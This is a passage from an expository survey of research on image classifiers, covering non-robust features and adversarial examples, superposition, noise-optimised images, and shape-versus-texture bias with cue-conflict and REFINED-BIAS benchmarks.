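Anyone can see cues like bird feeders and red stitching once somebody points them out. Static contains no such visible cues, but some of it might contain patterns that predict the class in photographs and are too faint or too fine for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that standard datasets contain many such patterns, and that adversarial examples work by altering them.

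### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. How furry a picture looks could be one. They shift and scale each feature so that it averages 0 over the dataset and has a variance of 1. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- **Useful features**, for which E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. E is the average over photographs x, so f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
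- **Robust features**, for which E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. The minimum is over all permitted small changes δ, so f still predicts the label after the most harmful one.
- **Useful, non-robust features**, which predict the label on unaltered photographs but not after the most harmful small change.

Suppose that every cat photograph contained a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels one brightness level (out of 255) too bright and one level too dark, and that dog photographs contained the reverse pattern. People would not see it, but a network could separate the classes almost perfectly by adding up the pixels with alternating signs. Changing every pixel by two levels would turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern, so this feature is useful but not robust. The animal's outline is also useful, and it survives a two-level change. Ordinary training rewards only correct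 labels, so it gives the outline no advantage over an equally predictive checkerboard.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph, and use gradient steps to change the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
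3. Label the changed photograph with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The limit in step 2 allows a change of about two brightness levels per colour value if the change is spread evenly over the image. In one version of the experiment the target class was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". The researchers repeated both versions on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

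| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs (nine groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the next-class version suggests that the changes contain patterns that also occur in clean photographs of the target class. If the changes had exploited only peculiarities of the first network, the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have been about 10%, the rate of random guessing. In the next-class version it should have been even lower, because all the training photographs of a class carry the same wrong label. A network that learned from their visible content would call clean birds "cat" and score close to zero. The test photographs were unaltered, so processing could not have revealed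 their labels, as it probably did in the retraining experiments with sufficient input subsets. On a separately collected test set, the two networks still reached 55% and 44%.

The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the nine groups. If the test photographs keep that proportion, a network that labelled every photograph "dog" would score about 58%.

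A control experiment supports this reading of the CIFAR-10 result. Adversarial training makes a network robust, meaning that small changes to an image seldom fool it. Each step finds the small change to a training image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network in step 2, the new network trained on the next-class version was only 5.8% accurate on the correct labels. It had learned the visible content instead, and gave 65.5% of clean photographs the next class on the list.

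### Replies and counterexamples

The online journal Distill published several comments on the paper in 2019, and the original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that a new network can learn some visible features from the random-class version. A small change can make a bird very slightly more cat-like in ways a person could in principle see, and over thousands of images this gives the visible features a weak correlation with the new labels. The original paper's control is consistent with this, since changes made with a robust network still gave 25.2% accuracy in the random-class version. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from visible features. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the next-class version to rule this out, because its visible features are strongly associated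 with the wrong label and a small change can't reverse that.

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) describes adversarial changes that contain no useful features. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still labelled the image correctly. The changes fooled the chosen network 99.3% of the time, but produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary adversarial changes of the same size. He then used the non-transferring changes in the next-class version of the relabelling experiment.

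| Changes made by | Clean photographs given the correct class | Clean photographs given the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, usual method | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ten other networks not fooled | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from the changes that didn't transfer, so an adversarial example can exploit a flaw in just one network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a network's flaws would not remove the ones that do. They also point out that only the non-transferring changes gave this result, which fits their view that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

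The reply is convincing on the main point, but the balance between the two kinds of feature depends on how the change to each image is limited. Nakkiran used the usual method but limited the change to each colour value instead of the total change. The new network gave the correct class to 23.7% of photographs and the next class to 40.4%. The network therefore relied more on the visible content than on the hidden patterns, the reverse of the original result, although 23.7% is still far above what the visible content alone would produce.

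Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet18 that had fitted almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

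Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the relabelling experiment works without adversarial changes, since a network can learn to classify from images that another network has simply mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied with the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such errors learns to associate green with "frog", which is often right. They regard this as the same process as in their own experiment, with one network picking up useful features through another's labels. That seems right, but people can see green grass. Learning from wrong labels therefore shows that the images contain useful features, but not that people can't see them. In the relabelling experiment, the evidence that people can't see them is the small size of the changes. The researchers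 describe the changed images as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but report no test with human viewers.

### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that a pattern should be called useful if it helps only with predicting labels. They used two altered versions of CIFAR-10 built by Ilyas and colleagues' method, one containing the features of an ordinary network and the other those of a robust network. On each version they trained a classifier and three kinds of model that learn without labels. The first learns by matching two altered copies of the same image, the second by filling in hidden patches, and the third by removing noise. They then tested how well a simple linear classifier could use what each model had learned, compared with the same kind of model trained on ordinary photographs.

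The lowest of the four relative scores was 0.791 for features from the robust network and 0.307 for features from the ordinary network, although the ordinary network's features worked well for the classifier trained with labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between classifiers of different designs, but poorly between classifiers and models trained in the other ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that depend on the training method.

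This limits the original claim without refuting it, because Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label. The test also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage, because each picture in Ilyas and colleagues' altered dataset mostly looks like a randomly chosen photograph with no connection to its label. A model that learns without labels has no signal that the faint pattern matters more than the visible scene, so it will probably learn the scene. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the faint pattern predicts the class, though it does suggest that the pattern carries little information about images in general.

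### Too many features for the available dimensions

A more recent explanation starts inside the network. A layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers, but a network may need to represent far more features than that. It can do so by storing them as directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Any feature that is present then also slightly raises or lowers the readings for others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, a unit-length vector, the reading for feature j is

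aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i.

A photograph contains only a few features, so their overlaps with "lion" add little to the lion reading. But suppose 1,000 features each overlap with "lion" by 0.05, and an image contains each of them at a strength of 0.1, with signs chosen so that every contribution is positive. Together they add 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 to the lion reading, five times what a lion feature at full strength would add.

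*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether overlap between features can cause adversarial examples, using small linear networks that had to represent many classes in a few dimensions. The adversarial changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Adversarial examples transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of directions, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements were free to differ.

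The effect was weaker in image classifiers. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlaps of the class directions and how an attack changed the other classes' logits was 0.89 when the last layer before the logits had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

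Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, they estimated superposition indirectly by training a second model to break the activations down into separate features. In the last stage of the network, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did. But researchers can't yet directly change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so they can't measure how much it contributes.

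On this account, the relabelling experiment works because the changes activate combinations of features that are each useful. The hidden pattern could then be a mixture of traces of ordinary features, such as fur or sky, rather than a single faint regularity in the photographs, like the checkerboard. The mixture would add up to "cat" only because of how networks store those features. Gorton and Lewis offer this explanation in a sentence and don't test it. It requires the first and second networks to store features in similar arrangements, which is plausible because both train on similar photographs. The remedy depends on whether the fragility comes from the networks' directions or from the photographs, since the same feature could be robust in a network that stored it separately.

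### Detail that looks blank

Some non-robust patterns may lie in the finest detail of an image. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Frequency measures how quickly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and sharp textures contribute to the high frequencies (*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, 2021). Smooth shading and large shapes are mostly low-frequency.

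*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) splits images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. A Fourier transform turns an image into a grid of wave strengths, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. Transforming back only the part of the grid within a chosen radius of the centre gives the low-frequency image. The rest gives the high-frequency image, which can look almost blank to a person. The researchers found that convolutional networks use this high-frequency part, and argue that this is why the networks' successes and failures on new images can seem odd to people. Engstrom and colleagues also discuss a demonstration that a network can learn to classify from the high-frequency part of its training images alone, and regard it as another case of learning from data that looks meaningless to people.

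Random static is full of the kind of fine detail that networks can use, because pixels that vary independently contain all frequencies in equal strength, and most of the frequencies on a pixel grid are high. This detail isn't necessarily arranged as it is in any class of photograph, but a search that changes single pixels can rearrange it freely without producing a visible shape.

### Images optimised from noise

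The experiments most like those with static start from noise and change the pixels by gradient steps, as Nguyen and colleagues did starting from a nearly uniform picture. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) that simply maximising an adversarially trained classifier's score for a class produces a recognisable picture of that class. The same classifier could fill in missing parts of photographs and sharpen blurred ones. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a robust classifier guides an image generator better than an ordinary classifier does, because its gradients show features of the class that people can interpret.

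Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary and robust networks. They took a training photograph from CIFAR-10, recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer, and adjusted random noise over 10,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations. A network computes its logits from that layer alone, so the finished image should get much the same label as the photograph. The image came to resemble the photograph with a robust network but not with an ordinary one. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on another dataset and describe the images from ordinary networks as noise-like and meaningless to people.

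The procedure was otherwise the same, so much of the unrecognisability must come from the ordinary network. Many changes can raise its score for a class without making the image look more like that class to people. Adversarial training makes a robust network much less sensitive to small changes, so a large rise in its score requires a large change to features that survive such changes, and people tend to recognise those features. Nguyen and colleagues had obtained clearer pictures from an ordinary network by blurring the image after each step, which hides the fine detail without changing what the network responds to.

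Ilyas and colleagues also trained a new network on the noise-like images made with the ordinary network, each labelled with the class of its original photograph. It classified 45.6% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the noise-like images must have contained patterns that occur in real photographs of the class. The same method achieved 87.7% when it started from other photographs instead of noise. Training on the noise-like images may have given a lower score because they look so unlike the test photographs.

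Making a network robust reduces its accuracy on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%, while raising it on adversarially changed ones from 0% to 70.90%. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because the robust network can't use features that are predictive but fragile. On the superposition account, the robust network has less capacity because it has to store fewer features. Milder training may reduce accuracy less, since *MAGIC* (2022) reports that a classifier trained against only very small changes keeps high accuracy and can still generate images.

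A robust network can also use cues that people would not accept. Neuhaus and colleagues first found the bird feeder cue for "hummingbird" in an adversarially trained network. A feeder is large and easy to see, so a small change to the pixels can't remove it, and adversarial training doesn't discourage the network from using it.

### From small changes to static

Most of the evidence for hidden patterns comes from photographs whose pixels were changed by a few brightness levels. It shows that ordinary networks respond to predictive patterns that people overlook, but not that these patterns cause the confident labels on static. Those labels could still be a side effect of how the network extrapolates to images very unlike photographs.

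The noise experiment on CIFAR-10 is much better evidence, because its images were unrecognisable and were not altered photographs. However, each was made to match all the last-layer activations of a particular photograph, so it probably contains more real evidence of the class than an image found by searching for high confidence in a single class. Nakkiran's non-transferring changes show that one network can also be highly confident when there is almost no evidence of the class. Robust networks can generate pictures successfully, but this doesn't tell us whether an evolutionary search would find static that they label confidently.

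Someone could test this by evolving static for each class on one network, training a new network on that static, and measuring its accuracy on clean photographs. Accuracy well above chance would show that the static contains real cues for its classes. Accuracy at chance would be less conclusive, because a network trained only on static might fail on photographs for other reasons.

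## When shape and texture disagree, which does a network follow?

The patterns in the relabelling experiments are too faint for people to notice, whereas anyone can see a texture such as elephant skin, but a network may still give that texture far more weight than a person would. Ordinary photographs can't show this, because an elephant's outline and skin both point to the label "elephant". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made images in which the outline and the surface point to different labels. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan. The experiment made "texture bias" a common claim about image classifiers and became the usual way to measure it.

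### How to put elephant skin on a cat

Geirhos and colleagues call such pictures cue-conflict images. They took the shapes from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, knife and bicycle. They took the textures from 48 images, three per category. The animal textures are patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface, so their texture images show many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only images that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly before any mixing.

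They combined the two sets by style transfer, which adjusts pixels by gradient steps while a trained network stays fixed, much like the gradient search for fooling images:

1. Run the cat photograph through the network and record the activations at every position. These describe which features occur where.
2. Run the elephant skin through the network. For every pair of filters i and j, multiply their responses at each position p and add up the products: Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p). The resulting table, the Gram matrix, describes which features occur together, but the sum discards where they occur.
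3. Adjust the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble the cat's and its Gram matrices resemble those of the skin.

There are 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The score leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture categories match, since they present no conflict.

Ten people looked at each image for about a fifth of a second. A burst of noise followed, to limit further processing in the brain, and they then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said only to choose the category they saw. For the networks, the researchers grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. The score is

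shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

and answers that match neither category do not count. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar bias, so the result is not peculiar to ImageNet.

### What training does to the score

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks follow texture because of the photographs they are trained on, rather than because of their design. If local texture is enough to tell the classes apart, training does little to make a network learn outlines. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, which renders every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture carries no information about the class. They used a different style transfer method for the test images, so that a network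 could not succeed merely by getting used to one method.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. It also coped better than an ordinary ResNet-50 with most kinds of image distortion, though not with blur, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower, at 60.2% against 76.1%. A network trained on both kinds of image and then further on ordinary photographs alone reached 76.7%, slightly above the ordinary one. It is doubtful that a preference for shape caused this gain, although the paper's subtitle, "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", suggests it did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured the same network's shape bias at 22.9%, against 22.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The further training on ordinary photographs had apparently undone the change in preference but kept the accuracy.

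Less drastic changes to the training images also raise shape bias, as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small usually keeps texture, such as fur, but loses the object's outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, combined with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7% with centre crops and to 71.1% with the combined changes.

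The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels on images altered in the same way gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for the difference. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 hardly changed the score (20.2% against 23.2%). Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on images with conflicting cues, including large letters built from small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the design of a convolutional network does not prevent it from classifying by shape.

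### Bigger networks, image generators and prompts

The classifiers with the highest shape bias are built from image generators. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, create pictures by removing noise. To classify an image with either model, the method adds noise to the image and has the model reconstruct it once for each class, using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name. The label is the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original image. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, a different type of generator. Individual people range from 92% to 99%.

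Jaini and colleagues suspect that removing noise favours the coarse structure of an image, since the reconstructions had mostly lost their texture. Their comparison with a ResNet-50, which isn't a generative model, supports this. When trained on images with the same kind of noise, it had a shape bias of 57%, or 78% when the test images were noisy too. In the noisy test, however, its accuracy over 17 sets of unusual images was only 43%, against 56% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Imagen also worked on images of only 64 × 64 pixels, which leaves little room for fine texture, but low resolution can't be the whole explanation because Stable Diffusion worked at 512 × 512.

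*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports a similar pattern in hybrid models, which are trained both to label images and to model which images are likely. Shape bias rose steadily with α, the weight given to the second task, and reached nearly 70% in the best hybrids.

Size helps as well. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights trained on 4 billion images, scored 87% in the comparison by Jaini and colleagues, while a much smaller transformer trained on ImageNet-21k scored 42%. The same CLIP network, which matches images with captions, scored 80% with one caption per class but 57% with 80 differently worded captions per class.

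Vision-language models score in the same range. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked such models to choose the best description of each cue-conflict image from a list, and their shape bias ran from 52.9% to 73.8%. Prompts that told a model to identify the shape or the texture could move the score as high as 72% or as low as 49%, with little effect on accuracy, and pushing towards texture was often easier. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that combining vision with language changes how a model uses visual cues, but their evidence for a general shift towards shape is mixed. Of the eleven models they compared with the image networks inside them, two had a significantly higher shape bias than their image network, two had a significantly lower one, and seven showed no significant difference.

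*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reports that image networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Imagen, as a classifier | 99% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion, as a classifier | 93% | Jaini and colleagues |
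| ViT-22B | 87% | Jaini and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet only | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP, one caption / 80 captions per class | 80% / 57% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, choosing from a list | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, strongly altered training images | 62% | Hermann and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |

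The claim that networks are biased towards texture holds at most for convolutional networks with ordinary training. Several newer models classify by shape most of the time when the two conflict.

### Is it a fair contest?

Even for ordinary convolutional networks, whether the claim holds depends on the test images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment.

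They argue that the texture images carry more than texture. Style transfer also copies colour, and some of the texture images contain contours and parts of outlines. A picture of many bottles, for example, contains many small bottle shapes. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged this and defined texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it is made up of objects. That definition is consistent, but it means a "texture" answer can rest on local shape or colour.

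Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all positions, so the texture has an advantage, as the tiled buttons did in the "remote control" example. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this by fading the texture outside the object. As the background faded, every model's shape bias rose. On a plain white background, vision transformers reached 70% to 80%, and one ResNet-50 trained without labels came close to 100%. The networks' texture bias was also less pronounced in a control in the original study, where Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. They considered these images harder to interpret because the distinction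 between texture and shape was less clear. Even so, the effect of the background seems large enough that the 22% for ResNet-50 partly reflects how the images were composed.

The remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the objects, so unsure participants may have looked for the icon that matched an outline in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues also ran a control in which ten people had to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of ignoring shapes. But the participants used the same icons, so the control doesn't answer the objection. Their shape bias may also mean that many of the textures were hard to name.

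Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to label both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. They measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answers and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. People agreed more about the shapes, with a kappa of 0.73, than about the textures, with a kappa of 0.29. They correctly labelled 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures.

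These figures allow a rough estimate of how much unclear textures could have inflated the human score. Suppose people had no preference between shape and texture, named whichever cue they recognised, and picked at random when they recognised both. If recognising one cue is independent of recognising the other, their shape bias would be about 71% rather than 50%. The measured 96% is much higher, so people probably do prefer shape.

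Some evidence suggests that the scores rank networks sensibly despite these flaws. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, measured shape bias without style transfer or conflicting cues. From each photograph they made one version with the texture smoothed away and another with the layout scrambled, then compared a network's accuracy on the two. Their score correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score across 43 classifiers. On the cue-conflict images, the convolutional networks ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L and RegNetY had shape biases of 18%, 35% and 46%. However, Heinert and colleagues divide each accuracy by its average over all the networks, so a typical network gets about 50% by construction. Their score can therefore show that one network favours shape more than another does, but not that networks as a group favour texture.

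### What a ratio leaves out

A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises ten times as much. Kim and colleagues point out that the score can therefore rise without the network getting better at recognising shapes.

Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell how far an image had been rotated, then trained a classifier on the features it had learned. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained with labels in the usual way. Almost all of this difference came from worse recognition of textures. The rotation-trained network named the texture in 29.8% of the images, against 48.2% for the other network, and named the shape in 14.2%, against 13.5%. Shape recognition did improve with the strongly altered training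 images, which raised shape answers from 11.7% to 38.3%.

The original study plotted the share of images on which people and networks gave either of the two correct answers, and Hermann and colleagues and Gavrikov and colleagues also report this share. The problem is mostly that later discussions often quote the ratio alone.

A related problem is that the test only considers a short list of labels. If a network scores "rabbit" highest, "cat" second and "dog" third, and the list contains cats and dogs but no rabbits, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues instead looked at the first choice among all the labels. Averaged over convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, it matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% under the short list. On about three quarters of the images, then, the first choice matched neither. The short list allows a fair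 comparison with people, who also had only 16 options. But it means that much of the evidence for texture bias comes from images that the networks do not really recognise.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. It has 20 categories, each with 300 source photographs. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive texture. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. People then discarded the images that came out badly. In a test with 66 people, kappa was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures.

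The score gives partial credit based on how the network ranks all the labels. An image scores 1/r if its correct label has rank r among the network's logits, so first place scores 1, second 0.5 and hundredth 0.01. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score over the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average over the texture images. The two are reported separately, though their ratio can still be calculated.

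| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CMT-B (convolution and attention combined) | 29.9% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

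The BagNet is a useful check because it is limited to tiny patches and cannot respond to a whole outline. As expected, its shape sensitivity is close to zero. The ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture, although it was strongly texture-biased by the old score. The largest change is for the adversarially trained network in the table, which has a strong shape bias by the old score but is less sensitive than the ordinary network to both cues.

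REFINED-BIAS also resolves a contradiction about accuracy. In the cue-conflict results of Kim and colleagues, ResNet-50s trained in different ways were more accurate on ImageNet the more they favoured texture, but networks of different designs were more accurate the more they favoured shape. With the new images and ratio, networks that favoured shape more were more accurate in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, those more sensitive to either cue were also more accurate.

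The new test also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validate it partly by checking that it gives the results they expect, for instance that adversarial training should favour neither cue. That expectation is questionable, because Heinert and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made networks more shape-biased, and optimising an image for a class tends to produce recognisable objects when the network is robust. The shape images are white line drawings, which are unlike photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had chosen style transfer to avoid that problem. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks name 46% of the test's shapes and 63% of its textures correctly, far more than on the cue-conflict images. The drawings are therefore usable, but a low shape sensitivity could still mean that a network handles line drawings badly. When the researchers added categories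 without a distinctive shape or texture, most differences between training methods lost statistical significance.

### The winner of a conflict

REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, whereas the shape bias score measures which cue the network follows when the two disagree. A network can recognise one cue and still follow the other. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on its activations just before the final averaging step. The classifier identified the shape of a cue-conflict image 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. The activations therefore contained information about the cat's shape, although the network's own label usually matched the elephant-skin texture.

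The outcome of a conflict also depends on how strong each cue is in the picture, as the faded backgrounds showed. Conflict tests are good evidence that texture can override an outline, which makes it less surprising that patterned fooling images with no outline get confident labels. They don't show how much the network needs texture in a normal photograph, where outline and surface agree. Burgert and colleagues argue that measuring this requires removing one cue and counting the errors.

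## How much accuracy is lost when texture or shape is removed?

Feature reliance is how much a network's accuracy falls when ordinary images lose one kind of information. If a network labels 90% of photographs correctly, but only 45% after a filter smooths away their texture, it keeps half its accuracy. Comparing this with the share it keeps when the photographs' shapes are broken up should show which kind of information it needs more. The comparison is fair only if each operation removes just the intended information, and if both destroy similar amounts of the information that separates the classes. This is hard to arrange, and two studies from 2025 and 2026 reached opposite conclusions about convolutional networks.

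### Silhouettes, glass figurines and jagged edges

Some early tests removed nearly everything except shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only on photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and can predict people's judgements about shapes. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, doubted that such networks recognise whole shapes. They noted that the networks in the earlier study correctly named 80% to 90% of coloured drawings, but only about 40% of the same drawings reduced to black silhouettes.

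Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper convolutional network. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of 20 photographs of glass figurines or any of 40 outline drawings, although people name such pictures easily. VGG-19 labelled a glass polar bear "can opener". It ranked "envelope" among its top five labels for 19 of the outline drawings, probably because these are white with thin black lines. VGG-19 did better on black silhouettes, with the correct label among its top five for 20 out of 40. That number fell to 7 when the same silhouettes were white on black and to 9 when they were red on white, with "fire engine" among the top labels for a red cannon.

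The researchers then separated global from local shape. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged the parts so that the outline no longer made sense but most of the edges survived. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. People named only 23% of the scrambled silhouettes after seeing each for one second, and 37% with unlimited time, compared with about 95% of intact ones. When the researchers gave the original silhouettes a sawtooth edge, people still recognised them easily, but VGG-19 could no longer classify them.

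They concluded that these networks have access to local shape but not global shape. Six silhouettes are too few to support such a strong conclusion, and scrambling did lower the probability of the correct label, which was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact versions. Hermann and colleagues could also recover the shape category of cue-conflict images from a ResNet-50's activations far more often than chance. The networks may therefore contain information about global shape that has little effect on their labels.

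The same tests are also weak evidence that the networks rely on texture. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports, as a follow-up, that the networks classified by texture when texture and shape conflicted. But VGG-19's first choice matched the texture for only 4 of 40 such silhouettes and the shape for 5, so it mostly recognised neither.

### Photographs turned into texture

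Brendel and Bethge, who built the patch-based BagNets, removed the layout of photographs while keeping their local patterns. They synthesised images to match each photograph's Gram matrices, which are used in style transfer and record which features occur together but not where. The resulting images contain similar bits of fur, wheel or leaf in different places. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original photographs and 79.4% of the texturised versions correctly (probably top-5 figures), so it kept 88% of its accuracy. People found many of the texturised images much harder to recognise.

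This shows that VGG-16 can classify an object without its layout. However, the procedure may favour the network, because it builds each image to match a network's hidden activations. Ilyas and colleagues showed that matching activations can give an image the right label even when it looks like noise. The synthesis also fails for ResNet and DenseNet networks, so the test could not include them. Researchers do not fully understand why it fails.

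### Eight hundred photographs, five versions each

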